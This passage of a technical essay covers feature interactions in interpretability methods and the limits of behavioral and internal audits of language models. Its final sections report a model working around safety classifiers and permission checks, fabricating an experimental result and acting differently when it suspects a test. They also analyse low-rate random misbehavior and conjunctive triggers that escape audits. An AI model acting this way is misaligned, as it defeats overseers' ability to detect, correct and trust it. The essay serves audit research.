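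A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the property it is supposed to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognizing the benchmark. When Sahoo and colleagues removed everything that the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

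This shows that the original result wasn't evidence of separate reasoning modes, but not that the model lacks them. The benchmark and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, so removing one also removes any linear trace of the other. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have removed a real signal. They also pushed the activations from one kind of reasoning toward another on at most 15 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The model then got 40.0% right, compared with 31.7% when the activations were pushed in random directions, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.286). With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

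Marks's "Alice" experiment avoids this confound, because both names appear with negated and unnegated statements. But readable XORs give other probes more ways to succeed without detecting the intended property. Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a model's label for a movie review, "positive" or "negative", is correct. As Marks points out, it could do well by checking whether "great" in the review and "positive" in the label are both present or both absent. That check is the negated XOR of two simple word features, and it doesn't require the model to represent whether the label is correct.

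## How much do interactions matter among the features of a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of features from a model's activations, so researchers don't have to choose the features in advance as they do with a linear probe. They use these features to explain and steer the model's behavior. An SAE reconstructs the activations as a sum of features, but the features' effects on behavior aren't always additive. For simple behaviors in late layers, adding up the effects works well, and interactions account for less than 10% of the variation. When researchers add several SAE directions to steer a model, interactions can account for more than half.

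### Training a sparse autoencoder

Let h be the activations of one layer at one position in a text. An SAE with m features first computes a number for each feature,

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a direction and cᵢ a constant. It then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m,

where vᵢ is the dictionary direction of feature i and b is another constant. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe the standard training loss, which is the average over many activations of

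|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of features with zᵢ > 0).

The first term penalizes errors, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The number of active features doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. In practice, training replaces this count with a smoother penalty or keeps only the largest zᵢ. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activations per position, *PolySAE* used dictionaries of 16,384 features with about 64 active at a time.

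Features combine additively in the formula for ĥ, but not in the layers above the SAE. Suppose two active features each add 1 to the input of a neuron in a later layer. The table shows the neuron's output when we remove one or both features, for two values of the neuron's bias.

| Features kept | ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + 1) | ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 1 |
| one | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 1 | 0 |

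With a constant of +1, each feature raises the output by 1 whether or not the other is present. With −1, the neuron computes an AND. The SAE's reconstruction is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

Whether the effects of features add up is also a separate question from whether the dictionary has a direction for their combination. The neuron that computes AND makes two features interact, even though the activations contain only the two separate features. And a dictionary might have a direction for a combination such as "Starbucks" whose effect adds to those of other features.

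### Measuring how well the effects add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala measured these interactions in three open models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one position and removed some of them by subtracting zᵢvᵢ from the activations. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a score for the behavior being tested, such as how much the model preferred the correct form of a verb to the wrong one. The other behaviors were copying a name, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing numbers.

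Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted predictions to 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128. They define the additivity residual of order r as

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best fit with terms up to order r) / (variance of the score over subsets).

SAR₁ is therefore the share of the variance that a sum of individual effects can't explain. In the table above, it is 0 for the neuron with the constant +1 and 1/3 for the neuron that computes AND.

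The main results come from layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. Across the 18 combinations of model and behavior, the median estimate of SAR₁ was between 1.5% and 8.2%. Individual effects alone ranked the test subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, where 1 means a perfect order. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raised this to 0.996. To check that the improvement didn't come only from having more coefficients, Ma and colleagues replaced the pair terms with 120 random third-order terms. The pair terms gave better rankings in all 18 cases.

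Even with a rank correlation of 0.978, predictions can be wrong about whether removing a set of features raises or lowers the score relative to the intact model. A sum of individual effects got the direction wrong for about 9% of the test subsets, and the fit with pairs got it wrong for about 5%.

Interactions among three or more features are probably smaller than the raw estimates suggest, because estimating the pairwise fit's 137 coefficients from 256 subsets is enough to roughly double its error on new subsets.

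### How much depends on the directions?

The effects might add up because the remaining layers are close to linear, in which case the effects of any set of directions would add up equally well. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and add up to the same total. Removing random subsets of the mixtures also disturbs the activations by the same amount on average, so the two sets differ only in how they divide the total.

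The SAE's own directions interacted less in all 18 cases, though sometimes only by a tiny amount. The table shows the median SAR₁ for four of these cases.

| Model and behavior | SAE directions | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B, recalling a fact | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

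SAE training never measures effects on behavior, so this is evidence that its directions are better parts than arbitrary directions. But a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more additive effects. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no positive relation to how often the sum of individual effects predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Where interactions are larger

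Interactions are usually stronger in early layers, because more of the model's computation is still to come. For fact recall in Mistral-7B, SAR₁ was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. For comparing numbers in Llama-3.1 8B, it was 32% at layer 8. The random mixtures showed a similar decline with depth, so part of the decline is not due to the SAE. In some cases SAR₁ rose with depth, such as from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27 for name copying in Llama-3.1 8B.

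The size of the change matters too. When Ma and colleagues halved the features instead of removing them, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine cases. The AND neuron shows how this can happen. Halving one of its inputs lowers its output from 1 to 0.5, and halving both lowers it to 0. The two effects add up exactly, although the neuron computes an AND when we remove the inputs completely.

The sixteen features are also only some of the active ones. In Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ for comparing numbers rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with twenty. The experiment selected the most active features, so it could miss a weakly active feature with a large effect. It also kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations throughout, which isolates the effects of the chosen features. But an explanation that uses only SAE features would also omit whatever the model computes from that error.

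All six behaviors are preferences about the next word, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks, such as writing a program or working through a proof.

### Steering with several features at once

Researchers steer a model by adding feature directions to its activations while it runs. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer and associated with correct answers. They measured the model's accuracy with 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects.

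A sum of individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its ranking of the combinations had a correlation of only 0.587. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779.

Part of the difference from the earlier experiment may come from measuring accuracy. If the right answer's score is 1.5 below a wrong answer's, and two directions each raise the right answer's score by 1, neither direction alone changes the model's answer, but both together do. Accuracy then shows an interaction even though the effects on the score add up. The directions also act in 16 different layers, so later layers receive activations that earlier steering has already changed.

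The pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but lowered it in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it fell from 0.506 to 0.416. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the results for individual subjects are less reliable than the overall result.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more extreme example. Two vectors each steer a model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. Hewitt also found a single vector that steers toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt found these vectors by optimization, so they show that additivity can fail badly in ordinary language models, but not that it often does for SAE features. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider SAE directions more natural than optimized ones.

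### When the dictionary contains a combination

A direction for a combination of features isn't evidence that the model itself treats the combination as special. Suppose two independent features are each active half the time, and the activations are exactly the sum of their directions, u and v. An SAE could rebuild these activations in two ways:

- with two features, u and v, of which one is active on average
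- with three features, for "only the first" (direction u), "only the second" (direction v) and "both" (direction u + v), of which 0.75 are active on average.

Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, so the penalty on active features favors the one with a separate feature for the combination, as long as the dictionary has room for it.

A linear probe can't read the XOR of the two features from these activations. A linear probe on the three SAE features can, by adding the "only the first" and "only the second" features, because the SAE's ReLUs have computed the XOR, even though the model hasn't.

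Some combinations of features need their own direction. The effects of two features on the average activations may not add up exactly, which can also make their XOR readable. A constant and one direction per feature then can't reproduce those averages, so a standard SAE must either learn a direction for the combination or leave the difference in its reconstruction error.

*PolySAE* handles these cases by adding products of features to the reconstruction:

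ĥ = b + Σ zᵢvᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼvᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖvᵢⱼₖ

With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. Koromilas and colleagues, who developed the method, instead compute about 64 weighted sums of the features, square each sum and learn a direction for each square. The squares contain products of pairs of features, just as (z₁ + z₂)² contains 2z₁z₂. Cubes likewise contain products of three features. For GPT-2 Small, the method adds only about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

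Across four language models and three kinds of SAE, adding products lowered the reconstruction error in three of 12 comparisons. In the other nine, the error was the same or higher. If products made up much of what standard SAEs miss, adding them should have lowered the error more consistently. They may not have helped more because the standard dictionaries already had directions for the most common combinations, or because 64 shared sums are too few to capture the products that matter.

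The individual features did improve. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the single best feature separated the classes in tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 8 points on average. The product terms may absorb variation that would otherwise make the individual features less distinct.

It is harder to judge whether the products represent real combinations of concepts. Their strengths barely correlated with how often the features occurred together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of features in a standard SAE correlated strongly (r = 0.82). But covariance measures how features vary together, so we would expect it to track co-occurrence. In a more direct test, GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and gave 12% of them a score above 0.9 for matching the concept the two features suggest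 together.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that the learned interactions can steer a model, but their experiment added only the two single-feature directions, vᵢ + vⱼ, and not the product direction vᵢⱼ. Adding the directions for "canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's activations, for example, led it to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions beat those of a standard SAE for 21 of 27 such concepts. This shows that training with products improves the single-feature directions, but it doesn't test what the product directions do.

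### Features that need several dimensions

A single feature can need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation of its coordinates splits them into two parts that are independent or never active together. For example, a feature that encodes a place by latitude and longitude can be split if the two vary independently. Points on a circle don't split this way, because each coordinate limits the possible values of the other. Real activations rarely fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come.

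An SAE hides such a circle by splitting it into many similar directions. The sparsity penalty favors this because a point with its own direction needs only one active feature, while describing it with two coordinates takes two. Engels and colleagues therefore sorted the dictionary directions for GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and examined the activations reconstructed from each cluster. The days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay on a circle in the right order. Their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined measure of irreducibility.

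They then tested whether larger models use such circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. They replaced the point on the circle for one day with the point for another and set the rest of the activations at that position to their average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at that position.

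The models therefore use the circle in their computation, and examining each day's direction separately hides the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on. The transformer trained on modular addition had to multiply sines and cosines to add two angles. The experiments on language models show that the angle matters, but they don't show whether the models combine it with the number of days by the same kind of multiplication.

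Engels and colleagues found few other irreducible features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, usually have more than two dimensions, or go undetected by their clustering method.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows how features in different layers contribute to a model's output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the fully connected layers (MLPs). A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing the layer's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to several later layers.

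The method also freezes the attention weights and the normalization layers' scaling factors at their values for that prompt. Each feature's total input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input words and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

The edges don't show whether the contributions interact. Suppose one of the features is the earlier AND neuron, ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1). When both inputs are active, each has an edge of size 1 to the neuron. If their effects were separate, removing both inputs would lower the output by 2, but the output is only 1, and removing either input reduces it to 0. The neuron ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + 1), which computes a plain sum, has the same two edges.

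To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the features and run the model again. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, lets them set features to any value. They have to remove both features at once, since removing just one lowers the output by 1 in either case.

Freezing the attention weights leaves out interactions between positions. Before an attention head turns them into weights, its scores have the form

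score = Σ qᵢWᵢⱼkⱼ,

where qᵢ is a feature at the position that attends, kⱼ is a feature at the position it attends to, and Wᵢⱼ is a learned weight. A head that connects pronouns to names, for example, gives a high score only if one position has the pronoun feature and the other has the name feature. With frozen weights, a graph shows the information that the head moves but not why the head attended to that position.

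Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns with pairs of features and add these explanations to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from the features it identifies and calculates how much of each score those features leave unexplained. Even a full account of the scores would leave out the interactions that arise because a head's attention weights must add up to 1.

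### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition would explain. Several 2026 studies argued that neurons are easier to understand than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons.

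In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between jobs and on how many weak activations one counts.

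A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each word through only a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, although some had several unrelated ones.

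In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's activations instead of what makes them fire. A neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

The number of neurons involved is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, enough to form about 41 billion pairs.

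Clear neurons don't imply weak interactions. In many recent models, including the one that Tigges and colleagues studied, each MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU. Two such neurons can compute XOR exactly:

x₂·SiLU(x₁) − x₂·SiLU(−x₁) = x₁x₂

This works because SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x. The table shows the output of each neuron before the subtraction.

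| x₁ | x₂ | x₂·SiLU(x₁) | x₂·SiLU(−x₁) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.73 | 0.27 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.27 | 0.73 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | +1 |

Each pole responds most strongly to one setting of the two bits, so each of the four has one main job in Cammarata's sense, yet the layer's output is a pure interaction. The neuron results are better evidence against circuits like the one Newgas found, in which every neuron helps compute thousands of ANDs and none has a main job.

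Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This could mean that many small effects add up until another answer scores higher, or that the neurons are redundant, which is an OR interaction. If they are redundant, removing them one at a time would make each look unimportant.

Neurons have one advantage over SAE features because they leave no reconstruction error to hold fixed. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's activations, so an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, apart from any constant. But later layers can combine those contributions nonlinearly, as they can with SAE features. Ma and colleagues compared SAE directions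 only with random mixtures, so their results don't show whether neurons interact more or less than SAE features do.

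## What can an audit of a model's behavior miss?

An auditor can observe a model on the inputs it happens to receive or test it on chosen inputs. Parity is very hard to detect by observation alone, but chosen inputs reveal it quickly. A behavior that requires many conditions at once is easy to recognize after it has occurred a few times, but tests may never trigger it.

### Watching and testing

If a model's output is the parity of 10 hidden bits among 100, an auditor who only records its outputs on random inputs has about 17 trillion groups of ten bits to check. Gaussian elimination avoids this search, but only if the auditor suspects a parity and the outputs contain no errors.

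If we can choose the inputs, 101 queries are enough to find the ten relevant bits. We run the model on any input, then flip each bit in turn and run it again. The output changes only when we flip a relevant bit. For n bits this takes n + 1 queries, however many bits are relevant. If random errors make each answer wrong 10% of the time, we can repeat every query 15 times and take the majority. The resulting 1,515 queries still find all ten bits with a probability above 99%.

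Flipping bits of one input shows which bits matter near that input, but it doesn't show that the function is a parity everywhere. We can test that by using the parity to predict the function's output on new random inputs. A function that differs from the parity on 20% of inputs would match all of 20 predictions only about 1% of the time, but one that differs on one in a million inputs would almost certainly match them all.

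Now suppose the model misbehaves only when ten of the 100 bits all have particular values. A random input satisfies this conjunction with probability 1/1,024. Testing a random input and then flipping its bits one at a time reveals the misbehavior only if the input meets at least nine of the ten conditions, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise, all 101 queries give the same normal output.

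Ordinary data are more useful here. Among 15,000 random inputs, about 15 trigger the behavior. Each of the ten relevant bits has the same value in all 15, while any given irrelevant bit has only a 1 in 16,384 chance of doing so. Each relevant bit also correlates weakly with the output.

| Behavior | Random inputs that trigger it | Correlation with each relevant bit | Chance that single flips from a random input change anything |
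|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 2 or more bits | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Conjunction of 2 bits | 25% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Conjunction of 5 bits | 3% | 0.18 | 19% |
| Conjunction of 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1% |
| Conjunction of 20 bits | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.002% |

Choosing inputs carefully doesn't help much with a long conjunction. Even if we know which 20 bits matter, but not what values they need, each test that fails to trigger the behavior rules out only one of about a million patterns. Once we have an input that triggers it, though, we can identify every condition by flipping each of the input's 100 bits one at a time.

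High-order parities are therefore hard to detect by observing a model without choosing its inputs, and long conjunctions are hard to detect by testing a limited number of inputs. A company that monitors millions of real conversations may catch a conjunction that its tests missed, if someone recognizes the behavior as a problem.

Some behaviors require both kinds of audit. Suppose a model misbehaves only if ten bits match a pattern and the parity of ten other bits is odd. Watching the model misbehave reveals the pattern but not the parity, because only the pattern bits are the same every time. Flipping single bits of a triggering input reveals all 20, since any one of those flips stops the behavior. Flipping two of the 20 at a time then separates the groups, because the behavior continues only if both are parity bits.

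Theory also allows for models with behaviors that no efficient inspection can find.

### Fairness in combined groups

The difference between XOR and its parts matters in fairness audits, which often compare approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants exactly when two attributes differ, with the attributes coded so that this means young women and older men. If the four combined groups are the same size, the approval rates are:

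| | Under 40 | 40 or older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Women | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a model rejects every young man and every older woman but accepts everyone else, an audit by sex alone or by age alone can find no difference. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering," after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. Michael Kearns, the paper's first author, also proposed the statistical query model.

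An auditor can easily check four groups, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combined groups. In a data set of 10,000 people, each group has about ten members, and its approval rate varies by about 16 percentage points by chance alone. If the model decided by tossing a fair coin, we would still expect it to approve everyone or no one in two of the groups. With 30 attributes, there are more than a billion groups, most of them empty.

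An auditor therefore needs a way to search for unfairly treated groups without listing them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a learning problem. They measure unfairness by the size of a group times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. Suppose the model approves 50% of all applicants but 70% of a group that makes up 10% of them. The unfairness is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If we guess that the model approves everyone in this group and rejects everyone else, we are right 54% of the time. Our advantage over chance is 0.04, which is twice the unfairness.

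Finding an unfairly treated group therefore means finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that the learner can't assume any rule in its class fits the data perfectly. By the theorem, an efficient auditor for a class of groups would give an efficient learner for that class, and vice versa. Both auditing and learning are computationally hard in the worst case, even for some simple classes of groups.

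If the groups can be parities, such as everyone with an odd number of ten listed attributes, the auditor's task includes learning parity with noise. Few people would consider such a group meaningful. Conjunctions such as "women over 60 who live in rural areas" are more natural, and an auditor can look for them by training an ordinary classifier to predict the model's decisions. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the classifier may have missed the relevant combination of attributes.

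Kearns and colleagues also turn the search into a training method, a game in which an auditor repeatedly finds the most unfairly treated group and a learner adjusts the model in response. They prove that the game converges if both players can solve their learning problems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often equalized treatment across the groups defined by each single attribute but left substantial differences between groups defined by combinations of attributes. The problem can therefore arise even in models that nobody designed to pass an audit.

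### Covering every combination of a few factors

Software testers face the same rapid growth in combinations. Thirty binary attributes form 435 pairs with four settings each, or 1,740 pair settings, and there are 32,480 settings of three attributes. But each test sets all 30 attributes, so it covers 435 pair settings at once.

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors occurs at least once. For three bits and t = 2, the four tests 111, 100, 010 and 001 are enough, because any two of the three columns contain 11, 10, 01 and 00.

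Eight tests can cover every on/off combination of every pair among 30 attributes. Each attribute is on in a different set of four tests that includes the first test, and there are 35 such sets. Any two attributes are both on in the first test. Each is also on in at least one test where the other is off, because their sets are the same size but not identical. Together the two sets include at most seven tests, so both attributes are off in at least one. The reduction compared with testing every combination is even larger when factors have more values. *Combinatorial Testing* reports that 45 tests can cover all pairs of values for 20 factors with five values each, which have about 95 trillion possible combinations.

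Tests that cover every pair of factors can still miss interactions among three. The four tests above all have an odd number of ones, so the parity of the three bits looks like a constant. They would also miss a failure that occurs only on the input 110.

How far testing should go beyond pairs of factors depends on how many factors real failures involve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2" as an example of a two-factor failure. In data from a range of applications, NIST found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives a maximum of six factors across thousands of failure reports. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) says failures typically involve one or two factors and generally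 fewer than six.

If no failure involves more than six factors, testing every combination of values for every set of six factors is about as good as testing everything. This takes far fewer tests than it sounds. The table shows how many random tests of 30 binary attributes we need before the expected number of missing combinations falls below one, and a good covering array needs fewer.

| Factors that interact | Settings to cover | Random tests |
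|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 26 |
| 3 | 32,480 | 78 |
| 6 | 38 million | 1,100 |
| 10 | 31 billion | 25,000 |

The rule about six factors is only an observation, and *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, another NIST summary, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Failure reports also leave out failures that nobody has encountered, which are more likely to need many conditions.

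The rule also may not apply to language models for other reasons. Conventional programs fail under specific conditions partly because programmers write explicit conditions into them. A language model can instead add up many weak cues until their sum crosses a threshold, so a failure may not have a short list of conditions. The auditor also has to choose which factors of a conversation to test, and a covering array doesn't guarantee coverage of any factor the auditor leaves out.

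How the auditor defines the factors also matters, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are ten ways to alter the image and ten ways to alter the question. If we treat these as two factors, we need 100 tests to cover all pairs. If we instead describe each alteration by its type (five options) and strength (two options), there are four factors, and 25 tests can cover all pairs. But the smaller set can miss a failure that needs both a strong blur and a mild rewording, because that combination involves all four factors.

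Researchers have adapted combination testing to neural networks, mostly for images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that composes images from known objects to test every combination of a few labels. Methods that try to cover combinations of neurons need a very large amount of computation for large models. The computation may not be worthwhile, since *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that covering more of a network's neurons doesn't reliably find more defects. According to *TestifAI* (2026), existing methods are designed to produce varied and thorough tests but don't model how the factors interact.

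None of this work shows how many factors are involved in language models' failures. SPEX found small interactions among words, which gives the rule some support, but it tests poorly for larger interactions, and its experiments used ordinary texts rather than rare failures.

### What 4,100 test sessions can cover

AI developers now run large behavioral audits before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes about 4,100 test sessions. In each session, an investigator model tests the new model in a simulated scenario from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behavior.

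As a rough guide, suppose the sessions were random and a behavior required 12 independent conditions, each present in half the sessions. We would expect to see the behavior once. If the conditions are rarer, the audit can miss much simpler combinations. When each condition is present in 10% of sessions, we would expect to see a behavior with three conditions about four times, but one with four conditions would have only a 34% chance of occurring at all.

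The real audit should do better than this, because an investigator can follow up on suspicious behavior and a session can include dozens of conversations. The scenarios also concentrate on situations where misbehavior seems likely. But these advantages help only with combinations that the scenario writers or the investigator think to try.

Anthropic lists seven blind spots, including very long conversations, languages other than English, work alongside other models, and tasks that are impossible within the model's permissions. These could also combine, as when a behavior appears only late in a long conversation in another language. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists such problems among its limitations, warning that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

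A small audit can also miss rare behavior. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If the behavior occurred at the same rate in test sessions, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have at most a 34% chance of including a single case.

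A model could try to avoid detection by misbehaving at random with a low probability. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could act at such a low rate by telling it to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Anthropic collected 4,000 samples in each of several settings. When the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action.

The model sometimes succeeded when the prompt supplied a random identifier or told it to write a random string and decide whether to act from the sum of the character codes. This kind of sum is closely related to parity. If the characters are random and the model acts when the sum leaves a certain remainder, you can't tell much from any small group of characters about whether it will act. But the strings the model wrote were too similar to one another, so it acted less often than 1% of the time.

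### Looking at features inside the model

Internal features could help an auditor find behaviors that don't show up in tests, but the usual methods also handle combinations poorly. A probe trained in one context can fail in another if it has learned a mixture of the intended feature and an XOR. Removing features one at a time makes redundant features look unimportant. A list of active features doesn't show which of them matter only together.

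Checking combinations directly takes many runs. An auditor who selects 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to remove. With a covering array, nine runs can cover all four ways to keep or remove the two features in each pair. One run removes all 50 features, and each of the others removes about 19. If the behavior changes, the auditor has to work out which features were responsible. Removing so many at once may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the behavior. Removing random subsets, as Ma and colleagues did, takes more runs but shows which pairs interact.

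Anthropic has used internal features in several audits this year. Researchers experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to pick out features that affected its behavior.

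A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can miss redundancy. Suppose an output is z₁ + z₂, capped at 1, and both features have the value 1. A slight change to either feature leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

Newer audits use natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In tests, automated investigators with this tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without it.

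Because the text describes a whole activation, it can mention a combination of properties that a list of features would separate. But training doesn't directly reward faithfulness in the descriptions, and, as with probes, the model may not use the information they contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

In the September audit, an investigator model used these descriptions to look for differences between what Mythos 5.1 wrote and what its activations encoded. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new strategy for a game had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. According to the descriptions at those words, it had never run the experiment and was making up the result. In a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, Mythos 5.1 behaved well, but the descriptions referred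 to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned.

Anthropic considered the findings consistent with earlier models and not a sign of significant misalignment. But the analysis started mostly from transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, and most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model. It was therefore better suited to explaining known problems than to finding behaviors that no test had triggered. It also included no experiments that changed internal features, alone or in combination.

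The November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 measured more of these internal states, including whether the model treated a situation as a test. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

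An average might not show whether awareness of a test changes a model's behavior, because the effect can depend on the situation. The September analysis found cases in which Mythos 5.1 suspected a test and behaved well, and others in which it thought the environment was fake and took an unauthorized action. If awareness improved behavior in some scenarios and worsened it equally often and by the same amount in others, the effects would cancel out in the average. To detect them, an auditor would have to vary the model's awareness within each type of scenario and compare the results.

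### What the model's written reasoning adds

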